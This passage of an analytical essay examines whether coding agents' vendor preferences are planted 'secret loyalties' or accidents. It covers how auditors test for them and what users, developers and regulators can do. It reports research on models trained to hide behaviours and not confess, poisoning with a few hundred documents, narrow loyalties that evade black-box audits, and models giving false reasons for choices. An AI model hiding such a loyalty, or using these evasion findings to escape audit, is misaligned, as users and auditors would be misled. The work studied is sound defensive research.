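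That experiment used a deliberate cue, but models do the same without one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) attributes such contradictions to a hidden lean toward yes or no, which the model then justifies.

An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the agent says it chose a queue because it was cheapest, the auditor doubles the price in the documentation and repeats the request. If the agent still chooses that queue but gives a different reason, price was probably not decisive. The auditor then needs to run the same test on requests where the agent chose other vendors. If nobody planted the preference, false reasons should be about as common there.

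Agents sometimes return to a familiar library after a user tells them to use another. *Would this change your answer?* includes a case in which a model followed what it already knew instead of the user's explicit request, and its reasoning showed no sign of this. A single override is therefore weak evidence that a preference was planted.

The auditor can request each vendor and count how often the agent refuses or substitutes another. Suppose the agent does so in 12% of runs that request Azure and 1% of runs that request Google. If control models do so in 11% and 1%, greater familiarity with Google probably explains the difference. If the controls do so in 1% of runs for both vendors, the agent's behaviour needs another explanation, but a flaw in its developer's training tasks could still account for it without a planted preference.

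Frequent use of an SDK in public code could explain why a model chooses it, but not why the model would also praise the SDK's vendor in a news summary. A model's knowledge of who made it could explain both, and xAI gave this explanation for Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) found no instruction in the system prompt to make such searches. Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts when Willison asked which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, but compared both sides at length when asked which side "one" should support.

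A coding agent could favour its maker's products because it believes that company made it. To check this, the auditor can tell the model in the system prompt that a different company made it. If the preference moves to that company's products, the model's belief about who made it is the likely cause. If the preference doesn't move, this explanation is weaker, although the model may not have believed the prompt.

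**Sibling models.** A difference between sibling models doesn't prove that someone planted a preference in one of them, because ordinary differences can be large. In agent runs, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost 23 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A preference that siblings share could also have been planted, because it could spread when one model is trained on another's answers. CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1's security bias, often in a stronger form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

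Models from other companies provide a better comparison. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that planted loyalties should not correlate across developers, since one person is unlikely to infiltrate all of them. If models from five companies share a preference, it more likely came from a common source. That source is usually public text, but someone may have written the text to create the preference.

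Training records can show what people did and sometimes why, which no test of the finished model can do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. An auditor investigating a vendor preference would want to know who added the examples that use a product, when they were added, where they came from, and whether anyone changed the weight of those examples in the training mix.

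Training records can show that a suspicious pattern was an accident. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) noticed that some of their models sometimes continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. Nearly all the cases came from models trained with a method called KTO, while counterparts trained another way didn't do it. The researchers traced this to a bug that had put user messages where the model's answers belonged in 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Without the records, it could have looked as if someone had targeted those models.

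Records have gaps, however. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a training set contained 100 million documents, a random sample of 100,000 would include at least one of them only about a fifth of the time. Individual examples can also look harmless. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that some training data passes on a trait without showing any sign of it, so reading the data is not enough.

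### How often auditors find hidden behaviour

Several studies have tested whether auditors can discover behaviour that researchers planted in a model. In the best known, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

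AuditBench repeats this exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. Its main set is 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and all 56 were further trained not to confess. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

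| Access or type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation plus the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model, averaged over all tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest type of model, averaged over all tools | 22.2% |

The best tool gave the model the beginnings of many different texts, without the usual chat format, and let it continue them. An outside auditor may not be able to do this, because commercial services often accept only chat messages. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse on average than the best tools that used only its text.

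Behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, were easy to find through conversation, and a constant preference for one cloud provider should be just as easy to find. Narrower behaviour was much harder to find. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely discovered this through conversation. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

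Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied an even narrower case. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations where they were trained to, and in at most one of 100 conversations about a different politician. The researchers then tried five text-only methods of getting the models to reveal the loyalty.

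None of the five methods ever worked when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, asking directly worked in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, and the other methods worked in 13% at most. An auditor should therefore list the vendors that might benefit, name each in turn and compare the results. Lamerton and Roger made this kind of comparison with four other politicians. In one test, naming the real beneficiary produced the behaviour in 18% of attempts, and naming the others produced it in 4% to 8%.

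Comparisons like this matter because a model with no planted preference can appear to have one. When an automated auditor was given both the politician and the trigger, its conversations drew loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of runs on the smallest model, even before any loyalty training. Similarly, a leading question about Amazon could make almost any model promote Amazon.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When one in eight conversations was part of the attack, five of the seven with the top rating were from the attack. When only one in 32 was, one of the three with the top rating was. These numbers are small, and the attack conversations were conspicuous because they encouraged violence. A training example that stores a file in Amazon S3 looks normal. To find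 a planted vendor preference, the auditor would have to count vendors across thousands of examples and look for a source that uses one product far more than other sources do.

These studies measured whether auditors could find a planted behaviour, not whether they could tell it from an accidental one. AuditBench didn't penalise auditors for making up to nine wrong guesses alongside a right one, so its 58.0% is not the chance that an accusation is correct.

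### Why an innocent explanation does not clear a model

Someone planting a preference could hide it most easily by strengthening one that many models already have. If agents already chose a popular queue 55% of the time, someone could raise that to 65%, and an auditor would find tutorials, GitHub counts and good documentation to explain it. The gap between the two Gemini models shows how large a planted shift could be and still pass for ordinary variation.

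A well-hidden planted preference produces the same evidence as an accidental one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an auditor who started with a 1% belief that the preference was planted should stay at 1%. A plausible innocent cause therefore removes the suspicion that the preference raised, but does not reduce the probability to zero. A failed search for hidden behaviour does not rule out planting either, since auditors missed most of the narrow cases described above.

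An innocent cause is more convincing if it also accounts for the size of the preference. Suppose a rival's SDK was missing from the training environments. If the developer installs it, retrains the model and finds that the preference has disappeared, the missing SDK was the cause. Researchers have not yet run this swap experiment. The auditor would still have to find out why the SDK was missing, because leaving it out would be a discreet way to plant a preference.

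If popularity, a clean test and clean records all count as signs of a skilful planter, no finding could ever clear anyone. The auditor should therefore write down before the test which results would lower the suspicion. These might include finding the same preference in several unaffiliated models, finding that the preference stays the same when the customer's name changes, and finding that the vendor's share of the training records matches its share of the public sources. A very skilful planter could satisfy all three, but would have to give up much of the benefit of planting the preference.

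### Whose intent counts

A vendor can plant a preference without the AI developer's knowledge. Suppose a database company sells an AI developer training tasks built around its own product, and rival databases don't work in them. If the company's engineers simply used the software they knew best, the bias is incidental. If they excluded rivals so that agents would choose their product more often, and didn't tell the developer, they planted the preference. The auditor can check the company's design documents and the tasks it has built around products it doesn't sell. If several competing products work in those tasks but only the company's own product works in the database tasks, carelessness is a poor explanation.

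An undisclosed deal is a clearer case. If a vendor pays a developer to train more on its product, and both expect the agent to choose that product more often as a result, the preference is a planted loyalty because it is deliberate and users don't know about it. Telling the auditor in confidence doesn't make it an openly commercial default, because *A research agenda for secret loyalties* counts users and operators among those who should know. A contract for cheap computing is harder to judge, because it might lead the developer to build its training tasks on that vendor's cloud purely for convenience. The preference would then be a side effect of the deal rather than its purpose.

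The hardest case is a developer that discovers an accidental skew toward its own products and keeps it. Definitions of secret loyalty differ on whether this counts. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires that someone intentionally caused the loyalty, which would exclude the original accident. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* requires only that the model's behaviour advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure, so the skew would count whether or not anyone intended it.

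The narrower definition is better for an accusation of planting, because keeping a bias and creating one are different acts. But the developer's responsibility changes once it knows about the bias. After users noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's views, xAI said it had "immediately investigated & mitigated" the problem (Fortune, 2025). According to Willison, it published a new line in the system prompt telling the model not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. A developer that found the same behaviour and quietly left it in place would have chosen to keep it, even if it began by accident.

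A developer may have a decent reason to keep a skew, either because the model writes more reliable code with the favoured product or because correcting the skew would damage the model's other abilities. The developer should then have test results from the time of the decision and should have no difficulty telling users about the preference. If the internal discussion was about sales, the preference looks more like a planted one.

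An auditor can avoid forcing such cases under one label by reporting who caused the preference and what they intended, who knew about it and since when, and who was told. If an evaluation in March showed the skew and the developer released the model in June without mentioning it, the developer's records are enough to prove that it knew. The auditor can report this even if nobody finds out how the preference began.

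## Reducing unwanted vendor preference

An agent's preference for a vendor costs the user the same amount whether it was accidental or planted, so it makes sense to reduce an unwanted preference even when nobody can establish where it came from. Users, companies that build agents, model developers and regulators can all help, but they first need to decide how an agent should choose a vendor.

### Equal shares, market shares or best fit

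Spreading choices evenly across vendors can harm users. Suppose a hobbyist needs file storage for a small photo app, and five vendors can provide it for $5, $5, $8, $20 and $40 a month. If an agent chose each vendor equally often, such users would pay $15.60 a month on average, about three times the lowest price. If the app also needed a database and a login service, and the agent picked a vendor for each of the three products at random from the same five, only 4% of users would get all three from one company. The rest would have more than one account and bill to manage.

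*The Invisible Hand* suggests matching models' preferences to real market shares. That would help Microsoft, which rarely appeared in the generated code, but a hobbyist would often get a supplier that suits large companies. Models would also rarely choose a new vendor, since it would have almost no market share.

Choosing the best fit for each task serves the user better, provided the agent gives reasons the user can check, such as the price at the expected usage, the hosting region and the way to export data. But when millions of people use the same few models and those models all choose the same product, any security flaw in it spreads widely, a risk that *The Invisible Hand* also raises. That is a good reason to vary the choice among products that suit the task about equally well, but not to give some users a worse one.

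The most sensible goal is for a coding agent to choose the product that best fits the task, and to choose equally often among products only when they fit equally well. Its choice would then depend on price but not on brand name.

### What users can ask for

*The Invisible Hand* tested seven prompts that might reduce vendor bias. The table gives averages across the study's seven models. The Gini index applies to new code and the replacement rate to code that already used a service.

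| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Gini index | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | None | 0.86 | 29.9% |
| Chain of thought | Think step by step | 0.87 | 26.8% |
| Debias | Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 0.87 | 41.3% |
| Quick Answer | Answer quickly | 0.87 | 43.7% |
| Simple | Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 0.87 | 43.6% |
| Multiple | Write five versions with different services | 0.76 | Not tested |
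| Ask-General | Do not change the service | Not tested | 19.9% |
| Ask-Specific | Use this named service | Not tested | 10.0% |

Naming the service worked best for existing code, cutting replacements by 19.9 percentage points. In one of the study's examples, a translation program failed because it never passed its login details to IBM's software. When asked to debug it, Claude-3.5-Sonnet rewrote the program to use Google's translation and speech services. A user could reduce this risk by adding "keep using IBM's translation service" to the request. The researchers warn that such instructions may work less well in programs that combine services from several providers.

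The benefit in ordinary use is much smaller than 19.9 points. The researchers tested 200 prompts with existing code and aimed to draw half of them from prompts that had already triggered replacements, so the starting replacement rate was 29.9%, compared with 2.0% in the full study. If naming the service also cut the 2.0% rate by two thirds, to 0.7%, it would prevent about one replacement per 75 requests.

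Choosing the prompts this way may also have exaggerated the improvement. If the "no remedy" figure comes from the same answers that the researchers used to choose the prompts, the rate would probably have fallen on a second run even without a remedy. Comparing the remedies with each other avoids this problem, and naming the service still did over 30 points better than asking for a fair answer.

Both prompts about fairness made all seven models replace the user's chosen service more often. The fairness wording may not be the cause, because telling models to answer quickly had about the same effect. Still, a general request for fairness is a poor way to protect the user's choice.

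For new code, only asking for five versions clearly helped. It lowered the Gini index by 0.10 but used far more tokens, and the researchers doubt that users would want five programs that do the same thing. The index also stayed high at 0.76, close to the 0.75 that a model would score if it always used the same five out of 20 providers equally often. Five versions may therefore give the user more choice without including less familiar vendors.

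A simpler method is to ask the model to rank the options before it writes any code. When Twist and colleagues did this for programming languages, models followed their own recommendations much more often. Supplying a list of products is less reliable, since it removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google in single answers but not in agent runs.

Instead of repeating an instruction in every request, users can put it in a project file such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent reads when it starts. For example, a user might name the project's storage service there and tell the agent to ask before adding or replacing a hosted service. Rules in such files nearly always worked for coding patterns in *Precedent or Intent?*, but the effect may be weaker for vendors.

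A company can also keep a list of approved packages and have a program reject any code change that adds a package not on the list. This works even when the agent ignores its instructions. The program should also search the code for unfamiliar endpoints to catch managed services. The people who write the list now decide which vendors the agent can use, and they can be biased too. If they approve only one storage vendor, they should record why.

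### Filtering the options and choosing at random

Companies that build agents can change how those agents choose. Blankenstein and colleagues separated finding the APIs that can do a job from choosing which one to use. A small model, Qwen3-14B, takes the user's question and a list of APIs and returns those that could answer it. A program then picks one at random and passes only that one to the main model.

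The researchers tested the filter on 1,000 questions, each with eight APIs, two to five of which could do the job. Of the APIs the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable (a precision of 0.996), but it excluded 11.4% of the suitable ones (a recall of 0.886).

With the filter and random choice in place, the combined score for API and position bias fell from 0.380 to 0.094. But one weather API still got less than its share, and the researchers suggest that the main model may have had trouble using it even when it was the only option.

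The filter can also introduce bias. It did worst on the 300 questions with only two suitable APIs. In 137 of them it kept just one of the two, leaving no random choice to make. If it usually excluded the same vendor, that vendor would be chosen less often, as it would be with a biased main model. A company using this method should track how often the filter excludes each suitable vendor.

Random choice suits small, interchangeable jobs such as looking up the weather, where a poor pick costs little and the next request can use another API. It is unsuitable for a database or a cloud platform for several reasons:

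- The user may be unable to leave cheaply once the product holds data.
- A product that can do the job may still cost eight times as much as another or store data in a country that the user's contracts rule out.
- Two developers on the same project could get different vendors for the same request.
- A coding agent often has no list to filter, so the company must write one, and a vendor missing from that list will get very few picks.

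For these products, the agent could first remove any that break the user's rules on price, region or existing contracts. It could then show the remaining two or three in random order, with the cost of each and the work needed to switch away from it. If the user has no preference and the products are about equally good, the agent can pick one at random, record the choice in the project's instruction file and use the same product from then on.

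### What model developers can change and record

Developers can remove some causes of vendor bias from training environments. An environment that lacks one vendor's SDK can favour that vendor's competitors, so developers should install the main competing SDKs, provide a mock of each service and check that the grader accepts a correct solution with every one. The products don't need equal numbers of successful attempts, because the agent may reasonably choose a product less often if it is harder to use even when everything works.

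A large developer should be able to afford the mocks. If each one cost about $20,000, as much as a cloned website, covering five vendors in each of 20 product categories would cost $2 million, though simple mocks should be cheaper.

Developers should also measure vendor choice before and after each stage of training, using the same requests each time. If a model picked one message queue in 40% of answers after pretraining, 43% after supervised fine-tuning and 80% after reinforcement learning, the developer would know to examine the reinforcement learning environments first. Without those measurements, an auditor would have to infer the cause of the preference from the finished model, perhaps after the developer had deleted the earlier versions.

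If a preference is unwanted, the developer could also retrain the model on more varied examples. *The Invisible Hand* proposes this kind of remedy but does not test it. The examples should show different products in the situations they suit, because training the model to use every vendor equally often would bring back the problem of the $40 storage bill.

For each environment, the developer should record who supplied it, who paid for it, which products work in it and which employee approved it. If the supplier sells one of those products or has a contract with a company that does, the developer should record that too.

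Users need less detail, but they should know about commercial ties that might affect the agent's advice. A developer could publish a list of its investors, cloud suppliers and partners that sell products its agent might choose, with the dates of each relationship. The dates matter because a tie can end quickly, as OpenAI's ownership of Statsig did. The agent could also mention the tie when it recommends one of those products.

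Developers could publish test results in system cards, their reports on new models. For each product category, a card could give the share of the model's picks that went to the developer's own products, its partners' products and the leading vendor, alongside the same figures for several unaffiliated models. Publishing the prompts as well would let outsiders repeat the test.

### Competition law in the United States

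The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, shows why a list of investors alone would not be enough. It covers three partnerships as they stood in September 2024, with some public information up to January 2025:

| Partnership | Publicly reported investment |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion |
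| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion |

The partnerships gave the cloud companies shares in the AI developers and certain rights to revenue. They also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years.

Some terms of the partnerships could affect a model's training more directly. They may allow the companies to place engineers inside each other's businesses. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, and at least one AI developer sought or planned to seek training data from its partner's products. Such arrangements could spread a vendor preference without anyone paying for it, but this is an inference from the terms. The FTC staff did not report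 finding such a preference.

The staff identified three areas to watch: access to computing power and skilled workers, the cost of switching cloud providers, and access to sensitive business information. None of the three is about which products a model recommends. The staff also say they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

The main US statutes that could apply are general and do not mention self-preferencing, the practice of favouring one's own products. The Sherman Act forbids monopolisation, and the FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition and deceptive practices. The FTC staff describe the analysis of the partnerships' effect on competition as "highly fact specific", so evidence that an agent often picks its developer's own cloud would be only a starting point. Deception might be easier to argue if a developer had promised neutral advice while deliberately training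 its agent to favour a partner, but this is not settled law.

### Competition law in the European Union

The European Union has more specific rules. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for some of their services. On 25 June 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that their cloud platforms, AWS and Azure, should be covered too, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission said that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud platform.

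If the Commission confirms this view, the two companies will have six months to comply. Foo reported for Reuters that the duties include limiting self-preferencing, working with other companies' services and letting customers move their data.

That decision was still pending in early December. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a decision was in draft. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported on 6 December that two unnamed sources expected the designation but the Commission had not confirmed it.

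Even if the designation is confirmed, the DMA might not cover a coding agent's choices. Its main rule against self-preferencing concerns ranking, which the law defines for search engines, marketplaces, virtual assistants and a few other services. The definition includes cases where the user sees only one result, which would fit an agent that picks a product. But it does not mention cloud services, so regulators would probably have to show that the agent counts as a virtual assistant or another listed service. The June announcement also didn't cover Google Cloud, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias toward its maker's products in VIBENCH.

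The Commission is separately investigating whether the DMA's existing duties suit the cloud sector, and it has consulted on AI more broadly. *Digital Markets Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that some respondents wanted firm enforcement of the existing rules, some wanted to extend the law to AI, and others warned against intervening in a market they considered competitive. The Commission itself favours special vigilance, and the briefing lists self-preferencing among the themes the Commission has found in AI services.

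Firm enforcement of the existing ranking rule would help with coding agents only if the rule covers the products that agents write into code. If it doesn't, regulators would need to extend the law or rely on general competition rules, which usually require them to prove market power.
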